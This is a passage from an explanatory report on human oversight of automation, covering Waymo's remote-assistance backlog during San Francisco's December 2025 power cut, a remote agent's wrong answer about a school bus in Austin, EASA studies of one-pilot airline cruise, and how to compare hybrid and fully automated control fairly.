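Suppose 3,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are busy (3,000 × 30 / 3,600). If the cars get into difficulty independently of one another, more than 35 agents would be busy only about 2% of the time, so a company with 70 agents would have plenty to spare.

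If every car makes four requests an hour, the same formula gives 100 agents, 30 more than are on duty. The cars send 200 requests a minute, and 70 agents can answer only 140, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the agents need nearly seven minutes to clear the queue.

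A waiting car that blocks a junction can also lead to more requests, because the driverless cars behind it may get stuck and need help too. The calculation in which 25 agents were enough fails when many cars meet the same problem at the same time.

Companies can prepare for this by calling in more staff or reducing demand. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are in real time and will take robotaxis out of service, add staff or move requests to another centre if necessary.

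### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days.

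According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests to remote staff. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

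Waymo later told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated between noon and 11 p.m. in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transport authority describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026), but the total must include cars that stopped more than once.

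Staff had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and the company once took almost an hour to respond.

The total number of requests doesn't fully explain the backlog. If the cars had requested a check at all 7,000 dark signals and each check had taken 30 seconds, the work would have totalled about 58 hours. Five or six agents could have done that in 11 hours if the requests had arrived evenly. The requests must therefore have come in bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds each or reached too few qualified agents.

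The power cut may also have interfered with the link. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. An agent who deals with one car at a time may advise it to move while another car is still in its way. Clearing such a jam requires somebody to look at the whole street and choose the order in which the cars move.

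Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these contributed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo representative declined to give officials the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised for the disruption but would not reveal the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

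Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's main remedy, however, was a software change that gave its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively and with less need to ask for help. Waymo also promised better emergency planning and told the city that it had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

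Asking a person to confirm an easy decision causes little delay when one traffic light fails, but when hundreds fail, the same check can stop cars that would probably have crossed safely on their own. Requiring fewer confirmations reduces that risk, but it also removes some of the human checks on a car that has misjudged a junction.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got its answer quickly enough, but it was wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

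At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction and no barrier between opposing traffic. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms (folding signs on the driver's side) were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

1. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and stopped, before any other vehicle had done so.
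2. Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car's first response was correct, and it would not have needed an answer if it had waited for the bus to fold in its stop arms. The human check turned a correct decision into a traffic violation, much as the supervisor in the earlier example overrides a computer that was handling a hazard well.

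The agent was also asked only to classify an object, not to judge whether children were crossing or whether the car should stay where it was. An agent who missed the lights or looked at the wrong vehicle could end the car's wait with a one-word answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered as they did. The picture may have been poor, the view may have been blocked, or the agent may have made a mistake. The other drivers may have contributed, because traffic moving past a bus suggests that it isn't loading.

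An agent's "No" is less reliable when the car is already confident that a school bus is loading. As a hypothetical example, suppose the car is 95% sure and agents answer correctly 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,500 involve a loading bus, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 95 of them. They correctly answer "No" to 495 of the other 500. So 95 of the 590 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong.

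If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the decision rule for overriding a driver gives a threshold of 1%. The car should keep waiting, even though its agents are 99% accurate. A second "No" from another agent would cut the risk to about 0.2% if the agents' errors were independent, but both might misread the same unclear picture. The real car may have been much less than 95% sure, in which case a "No" should count for more.

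### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances.

A car can use its own sensors to check a path that an agent suggests, for example by detecting a cyclist or a wall in the way. It can't check the agent's answer to a question of fact like this, because it asked the question when it was unsure itself. In Austin, the road ahead may well have been clear, so a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car. The car would have needed a rule that one person's answer can't outweigh strong evidence of a school bus.

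The incident shows that a promise to reject unsafe paths doesn't cover every kind of mistake, and that a vehicle can break an important traffic law without hitting anything. One incident isn't enough to tell how often cars accept bad advice.

Senator Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and that those staff needed a local driving licence but not an American one. It argued that they might not know US road rules, and that the licence and a slow connection might have contributed to what happened in Austin. But the agent was in Michigan, so the licence rule for overseas staff doesn't explain the agent's answer. Waymo gives the median delay for its US staff as 150 ms, and a short delay doesn't explain the answer either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

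The incident is therefore poor evidence against using overseas staff in particular, but it isn't evidence that the practice is safe either. Unfamiliarity with American roads could still cause mistakes in other cases. Waymo says it trains its agents in the Philippines on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

### The earlier violations and the recall

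Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the agent's mistake, and a software fault had caused many of the cases. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said it had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room.

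| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Georgia |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the software in every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | The agent in Michigan answers "No" |
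| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

When NHTSA opened the first investigation, it reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said no collisions had resulted.

By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. NHTSA wanted to know whether the company would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused because it believed the new software had made its cars safe enough, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

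In the January incident, by contrast, the car stopped and asked for help, and went only after the agent answered. Fixing the original software fault would not prevent a human agent from wrongly saying there is no bus. The recall may also have failed to fix that fault. In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established what caused them.

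Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations lead to citations only if somebody records them. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says that Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while cases in Atlanta became known only because people happened to see them.

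Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars may have violated school bus laws about ten times as often as human drivers, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. Five human drivers also passed the same bus on 12 January, and a fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered. Koopman also argues that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or kept the cars away from buses until the fix was shown to work. Either measure would have removed the danger without relying on a remote agent to recognise a bus.

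### The companies' defence

The companies mainly argue that remote assistance adds a safeguard to a car that can already drive safely. They say the car remains in control and stops safely if a request goes unanswered, and that a person can resolve unusual situations where the car might otherwise wait indefinitely. Motional says its remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo also points to its low rate of serious crashes, but that figure covers all its driving, so it can't show whether its remote agents help.

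Companies also expect to need less remote help as their software improves. Waymo says that its cars make materially fewer requests per mile than before. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company attributes this to better lane changing and avoidance, and it trains the software on paths that its agents have reviewed. The smaller share doesn't prove that total requests have fallen, because other kinds may have increased.

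Waymo's training includes simulations built from real events, and agents have to pass a new course every six months. The company immediately suspends the certification of any agent who makes a mistake until they retrain. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry best-practice guide. The audit preceded the Austin incident, and even a well-trained agent can give a wrong answer.

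In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard, but he objected to the lack of oversight and asked the agency to investigate.

### Rules for remote staff

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. California, where Waymo and several of its competitors operate, adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules require a special permit for remote drivers but only a valid driving licence for remote assistants, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft would have required a permit for both. The final version follows the companies' distinction between advice and control, although the Austin case shows that advice can determine whether a car moves.

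The rules also address some of the problems in San Francisco. Public officials can send an electronic message telling driverless vehicles to leave an area, and the companies must respond promptly. Manufacturers must report any vehicles that become immobilised. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)).

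Federal regulators have moved more slowly. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. Three weeks later, it began updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and invited comments on topics including remote assistance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would go further, with compulsory emergency hotlines, electronic exclusion zones and enforceable performance standards for operators.

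NHTSA is funding a three-year project to gather data for the first national performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A useful standard for remote assistance could test how long vehicles wait for a response when hundreds request help at once, and what they do when the response is wrong.

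## Can automation replace the second pilot?

An airliner over the ocean can't stop and wait for a remote agent, as a driverless taxi can when its software can't handle a situation, so it carries a second pilot. European rules generally require two pilots on commercial jets and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whether automation could do some or all of the second pilot's work.

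### Two proposals

EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot operations (SiPO). In eMCO, two pilots take off and land together, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In SiPO, the only pilot on board flies the whole way.

Airlines put three or four pilots on the longest flights, so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other rested, two might be enough, and two-pilot crews could make longer flights than they do now (Ferraiuolo, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, 2025). But Zon and Roelen (*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025) did not expect airlines to save money unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of such a plan. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures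 and training.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under a practice called controlled rest, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then has 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control again. The study's version of one-pilot cruise lasts 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needs to wake up and be briefed. The pilot flying has to stay strapped in throughout, although healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average.

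The autopilot would fly during these 150 minutes, and the pilot on duty would wake the other pilot if the work became too much for one person. If the pilot on duty collapsed, the computer would also have to deal with any emergency that couldn't wait for the other pilot. The table draws on *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024).

| Event | What the computer would have to do | State of the technology |
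|---|---|---|
| The cabin loses pressure | Begin an emergency descent | Airbus, Dassault and Garmin already offer this |
| Another aircraft comes too close | Fly the manoeuvre that TCAS selects | Already in use on some Airbus aircraft |
| Instruments or other systems fail | Keep the autopilot working | Airbus says it has a sufficiently robust autopilot |
| An engine fails over high mountains | Avoid the ground | In use on fighters; airlines could also keep two pilots awake on these routes |
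| An engine catches fire | Shut down the correct engine and put out the fire | A requirement for future aircraft |
| The pilot collapses or falls asleep | Notice, and wake the other pilot | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation |

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, did most of the research and published their final report in June 2025. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed pilots, using 6,300 of the 6,645 complete responses. They also compared how one pilot and two pilots would handle events such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger. They tested crews in an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep and fatigue, and in an A350 simulator to study failures and other problems during the flight.

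### Waking up to an engine fire

People are often groggy and slow to think just after waking, a state researchers call sleep inertia. Earlier studies found that it can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time. Pilots in the survey who had experienced it estimated that it lasted 17 minutes on average, but people are poor judges of their own grogginess.

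The A320 experiment tested whether a pilot who had just woken up could help with an emergency (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). Five two-pilot crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30, each first officer put on a sleeping mask and tried to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew.

For three crews, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150 minutes and faced the same two events about 40 minutes afterwards, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

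| Minutes from the fire warning until the crew ... | First officer awake for an hour (two crews) | First officer just woken (three crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the engine's fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cleared the warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The crews with a newly woken pilot did the urgent steps almost as quickly as the others. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning isn't urgent. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to help. His captain put out the fire alone, checking his own work as best he could, and said it took more effort.

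Five crews are too few to show that grogginess is harmless. The two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep, which probably made them less groggy than waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would have. The experiment also measured speed, but grogginess usually affects accuracy more. Fighting an engine fire mainly means following a checklist. Choosing where to divert takes more judgement, but Fischer and colleagues would have needed many more crews to analyse that decision.

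The captains may have been a bigger problem than the first officers. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One captain said he was getting so tired that he would soon have woken his colleague anyway. However, the experimenters did not allow coffee or snacks, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout. The results therefore can't show how much of the fatigue came from flying alone rather than from getting up in the middle of the night.

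### Becoming a crew again

A pilot who has been asleep for an hour has missed the radio calls, the weather updates and any small faults. The three crews whose rest was cut short said it was difficult to start working as a team again. One captain slowed down after the airport closed to give the first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether such a decision might be unsafe.

The researchers had not given the crews a specific briefing to use after an interrupted rest, so a better procedure might solve part of this problem. Zon and Roelen suggest showing a summary of what changed during the rest on the cockpit screen, which the returning pilot could read before talking to the other pilot.

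A rule that keeps the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time may be harder to follow. In the A350 experiment, most participants struggled to stick to such a rule. Several called it unrealistic, especially when the sleeping pilot is the captain. An experienced captain who wakes to a serious emergency is unlikely to leave it to a junior colleague for 20 minutes.

### The wrong airport

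In another part of the A350 experiment, a passenger fell ill while one pilot was flying alone. One participant chose the wrong airport for the diversion. The mistake was not corrected until the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together, using a standard method of listing the facts, options, risks and benefits before choosing.

This is what pilots mean by cross-checking, and almost all the participants worried about losing it. We can't tell from one mistake how often a lone pilot would choose badly, and Zon and Roelen don't give the number of participants. Two pilots can also miss a mistake. In February 2015, the crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 shut down the working engine after the other lost power, and 43 people died in the crash in Taipei.

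Zon and Roelen expect that software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. The pilot would have to check the rest alone, and a pilot who has misread a weather report may well repeat the mistake when reviewing the plan.

Software that checks for only some kinds of mistake may not be enough to replace a second pilot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lone pilot chooses an unsuitable airport in 10 of every 1,000 diversions. A second pilot who catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would miss 1. If 60% of the mistakes involve fuel or runway length, software that catches all of those but no others would miss 4.

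Waking the other pilot early can help. In the A350 experiment, pilots who woke their colleague as soon as the passenger's illness looked likely to become a problem had a lower workload than those who waited. But they first had to recognise that they would soon need help.

### Noticing that a pilot is ill or asleep

Two pilots sitting side by side constantly check on each other, often without meaning to. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated, with a range from 30 seconds to 4 minutes. EASA's researchers still used that average as the standard an automatic system would have to match.

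Researchers found no monitoring system that could replace the second pilot. Heart monitors pick up interference when the wearer moves, and eye-tracking cameras can be unreliable when the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. A very sensitive sensor will keep waking the other pilot with false alarms, but a less sensitive one may take several minutes to detect that a pilot is asleep or dead. Pilots may also refuse constant medical monitoring, and European privacy law may forbid it.

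A computer can instead monitor the pilots for a lack of activity. Boeing has a system that displays a message if nobody has touched certain controls for a set time. Airbus was developing a similar one in the early 2000s, but a test with 28 pilots found that their use of the controls was not enough to detect fatigue reliably. During the cruise, an alert pilot may not need to touch the controls for a long time.

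The computer could prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, but pressing it can become a habit, as on trains. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew would find out after 7.5 minutes on average, five times as long as the colleague took in the 1971 study. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

A slow response isn't necessarily dangerous when the autopilot is flying. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million hours, which is close to the researchers' upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64, and a fault that only a person can handle occurs once in 10,000 hours. If the two are unrelated, the chance of such a fault in the 35 minutes after a collapse is about 1 in 17,000, so both would happen about once in 17 billion hours.

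A sudden loss of cabin pressure can create an emergency and also incapacitate the pilot who has to handle it. At 35,000 feet, a pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before becoming unable to act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. Automation might do better than a second pilot in this case. In 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522, and all 121 people on board died. An automatic descent could have brought the plane down to breathable air.

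Sudden collapse is only one kind of incapacitation. Of the 4,161 pilots in the survey who described a specific type, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% stomach illness. A tired pilot may make poor decisions while still answering the radio and pressing buttons. A colleague might notice this in conversation even if a sensor might miss it.

The survey can't show how common these problems are. Respondents reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 flight hours on average, roughly 100 times the upper estimate for sudden collapse in the older group. They relied on memory, the definition was loose, and pilots who had seen a colleague fall ill may have been more likely to respond. Pilots' unions, which oppose flying with fewer pilots, also helped distribute the survey.

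Losing the second pilot would affect medical standards too. The usual method of assessing a pilot's health assumes that a second pilot cuts the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. To give the same protection, an automatic substitute could fail in no more than one in 1,000 cases of incapacitation. Under current European rules, airline pilots over 60 could not fly alone during the cruise.

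### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that one-pilot cruise "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. The main gaps were in detecting incapacitation, cross-checking and dealing with sleep inertia.

This does not show that such flights are unsafe. The researchers did not estimate an accident rate for either arrangement or fly an aircraft with all the proposed equipment. The manufacturers had not given them details of several systems, including those for monitoring the pilot and briefing a pilot who has just woken up, so they couldn't tell whether these systems would close the gaps.

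It is still a good reason not to change the rules yet. A manufacturer that wants to remove a proven safeguard should have to show that the replacement works, and a system that researchers cannot examine doesn't count as evidence. The lack of a clear difference between five crews also doesn't show that the two arrangements are equally safe.

### The manufacturers and the unions

Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, airlines and pilots' associations were in the group that advised the researchers. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said aircraft for one-pilot cruise should manage drowsiness and incapacitation, reduce workload, help the pilot deal with failures and allow a safe toilet break. These aims cover most of the problems the study later described, but Airbus did not explain how it would achieve them.

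Manufacturers can also argue that a planned sleep is better than two exhausted pilots struggling to stay awake. The survey suggests that fatigue is already a problem with two pilots in the cockpit. Zon and Roelen agree that pilots would get more chances to sleep, but could not say whether they would be better rested overall. In the A320 experiment, two first officers had the full rest period. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than his captain, and the other was just as tired as his.

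Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States and the European Cockpit Association, oppose both proposals. They argue that the second pilot is an essential safeguard and that the main motive for removing that pilot is to save money. Because unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, neither side's position is strong evidence by itself. Pilots in the A320 experiment were concerned that junior pilots would have fewer chances to learn from experienced ones if each spent hours flying alone.

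### One pilot for the whole flight

With only one pilot on board, there is nobody to wake up. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, compare several possible backups:

- **A trained crew member:** A flight attendant could take over in an emergency, but would need regular practice, and every flight would have to carry one.
- **A pilot on the ground for each flight:** This person could do the second pilot's job throughout, but the airline would still be paying two pilots and would also depend on a data link.
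- **A pilot on the ground for several flights:** This would need fewer people, but they would have to take in an unfamiliar emergency quickly, much like the remote agents who help driverless taxis.
- **Automation:** The computer would take over if the pilot became incapacitated.

The last option needs an aircraft that can fly almost entirely by itself. A pilot might collapse during take-off or just before landing, when even a few seconds without control could cause a crash. The computer would have to detect the collapse almost at once, then abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport and land. On a normal flight, the pilot would mostly be supervising a computer that could fly the aircraft alone, and people do that kind of supervision badly.

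A lone pilot would still be useful for decisions that nobody had programmed, but might have to make one suddenly after hours with little to do. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that manufacturers had to solve several significant problems before single-pilot flights could be as safe as today's flights.

Some small business jets, such as the HondaJet, already fly with one pilot. They show that one person can do the work in a small aircraft with the right equipment, but regulators accept a higher risk for these jets, partly because an accident would kill fewer people.

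### Small aircraft that land themselves

US accident records from the 1980s list 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and other on-demand flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. These figures show that a backup is valuable, but they don't show that it has to be human, because the charter aircraft of the time could not land themselves.

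Garmin's Autoland now provides a backup for the pilot in some small aircraft. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, lands and stops on the runway.

Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Its automatic radio message reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They had chosen to leave the system on because they were flying in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

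The landing shows that a computer can bring an aircraft down safely outside a test, although one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The computer needed little information about the pilots to do this. Autoland could help passengers survive if a lone pilot collapsed, but it could not question a conscious pilot's choice of airport and help find a better one, as the second pilot did after coming back in the A350 simulator.

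## How can a hybrid be compared fairly with full automation?

A fair test of hybrid control needs at least three groups on the same routes and in the same conditions: the person alone, the computer alone, and the two together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person alone has 30 crashes per 10 million miles, a computer alone has 10, and the two together have 15. Comparing the hybrid only with the person would show that it halves the number of crashes, but not that adding the person to the computer leads to five more crashes per 10 million miles.

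A hybrid car can be compared with the same car without its driver, or with a car designed to be driverless. Removing the driver and leaving the software unchanged measures what the driver contributes. But a company building a driverless car would also add sensors and make the car stop safely when something fails, so deciding which car to build requires comparing the best version of each design.

The Michigan steering experiment had all three arms, but the European crew study had no crew that kept both pilots awake for comparison.

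### What experiments outside transport have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had all three arms. They expressed each result as an effect size:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The average of 370 effect sizes was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small but clear shortfall. The combinations did beat the person alone, by 0.64.

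The result depended on whether the person or the computer was better at the task alone. When the person was better, the combination did better than either, with an average g of 0.46. When the computer was better, adding a person made the result worse, with an average g of −0.54. One of the cited experiments used the same design for three tasks, with a computer that was equally accurate in each. The table shows the results for two of the tasks.

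| Task | Computer alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the computer. If so, people will be least useful as a check on computers that drive better than they do.

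The same team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. On average, a person and a computer together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the computer alone, so most of this research still can't show whether the person was needed. Combinations did better when the person and the computer handled separate parts of the task, although other differences between the experiments might explain that. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the team checked only small samples of their work.

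Choosing the better solo arm after seeing the results is also slightly unfair to the combination. Suppose all three arms would average 20 crashes in the long run. One solo arm will usually have fewer crashes than the other by chance, and the lower count will average about 17.5. The combination will still average 20, so it tends to look worse even though it is equally good. A driving study can avoid this by choosing in advance to compare the combination with the computer alone.

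### Why driving may be different

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the computer gave advice and the person made the final decision. Someone identifying a bird can study the picture and the advice together, and has good reason to stay alert when the computer is wrong a quarter of the time. A driver supervising an automated car may have two seconds to respond to its first mistake in months. Supervised driving could therefore do worse than these averages suggest.

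A hybrid in transport could also do better than the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests, because they left out tasks that one party cannot do alone, such as flying an unstable fighter. Most of the experiments also scored every mistake equally. A person who makes more small mistakes than the computer but prevents a few fatal ones could still be worth having, a point they make about medical scans and bail decisions. Their analysis is a strong reason to test the computer alone, but it is weak evidence of what that test would show in a car or an aircraft.

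### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile | Collisions divided by distance | How severe they were, and how many went unreported |
| Disengagements | How often the automation switches off or the person takes over | Whether anything would have gone wrong |
| Takeover quality | How quickly, smoothly and safely the person resumes control | How often the vehicle needs a takeover |
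| Workload | How hard the person is working | Whether an easy job has stopped them paying attention |
| Delay and stoppages | Time lost and roads blocked | Whether stopping was the safe choice |

A design can do well on one of these measures by doing badly on another. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit very little, but it may block an ambulance, as some did in the San Francisco power cut. Researchers therefore need to choose their main measure before the test and report the others too.

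A fair comparison needs one definition of "crash", because many crashes are never reported. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, puts reported crashes in the United States at 190 per 100 million miles and the estimated true total at 382. Comparing a company's log of every scrape with police reports would therefore make its cars look twice as dangerous as human drivers even if they were equally safe.

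Disengagement counts are a particularly poor basis for ranking companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that California collected these counts to describe each company's testing, and that companies chose their own vehicles and routes. A company could improve its figure by testing on easier streets. National crash reports don't include the miles driven, so a company with ten times as many cars will probably report more crashes even if each car is safer.

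Records that contain only crashes can also mislead readers about which kinds are increasing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total only if its rate falls faster than the total rate. For example, if automation cuts rear-end crashes from 40 to 30 per 10 million miles and all others from 60 to 20, rear-end crashes rise from 40% to 60% of the total even though their rate falls by a quarter.

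### Would there have been a crash without the person?

Test operators often take over as a precaution, so not every intervention prevents an accident. Engineers can estimate how many do by replaying each one in a simulator without the operator taking over, a method called counterfactual simulation.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019, with a trained operator in every car:

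1. Engineers gave the simulator the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover. They then ran the software version that the car had been using.
2. They checked whether the car's simulated path crossed the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how that person would have reacted.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the collision would have been.

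The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing and speeds up again. In the replay, without the operator's input, the car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

Only 29 of the replays ended in contact, and more than 99.9% did not. There must therefore have been at least 29,000 takeovers, of which fewer than 1 in 1,000 prevented a collision. The cars also had 17 actual contacts with an operator on board. If these would also have happened without an operator, the computer alone would have had 46 contacts, and the operators prevented nearly two thirds of them.

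These operators were trained to do nothing but watch the system, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary car owners. Waymo also simulated other road users with its own models, which gave one fixed response to each situation, whereas real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

The choice of driver model can decide the result of the comparison. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) counts an emergency braking activation as justified if a collision would have followed without it, assuming the driver hasn't noticed the hazard and carries on as before. Suppose 100 activations pass this test, but 95 of the drivers would have braked in time anyway. The system correctly identified the danger in all 100 cases but prevented only five collisions.

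A model of a very careful driver causes the opposite problem. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulated car followed another that braked suddenly. A widely used driver model, on its standard settings, kept such large gaps that there were no collisions. A hybrid tested with that model would look safe whatever its computer did.

### How many miles are enough?

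Engineers could avoid most of these assumptions by letting each design drive and counting the deaths. The difficulty is that deaths are rare.

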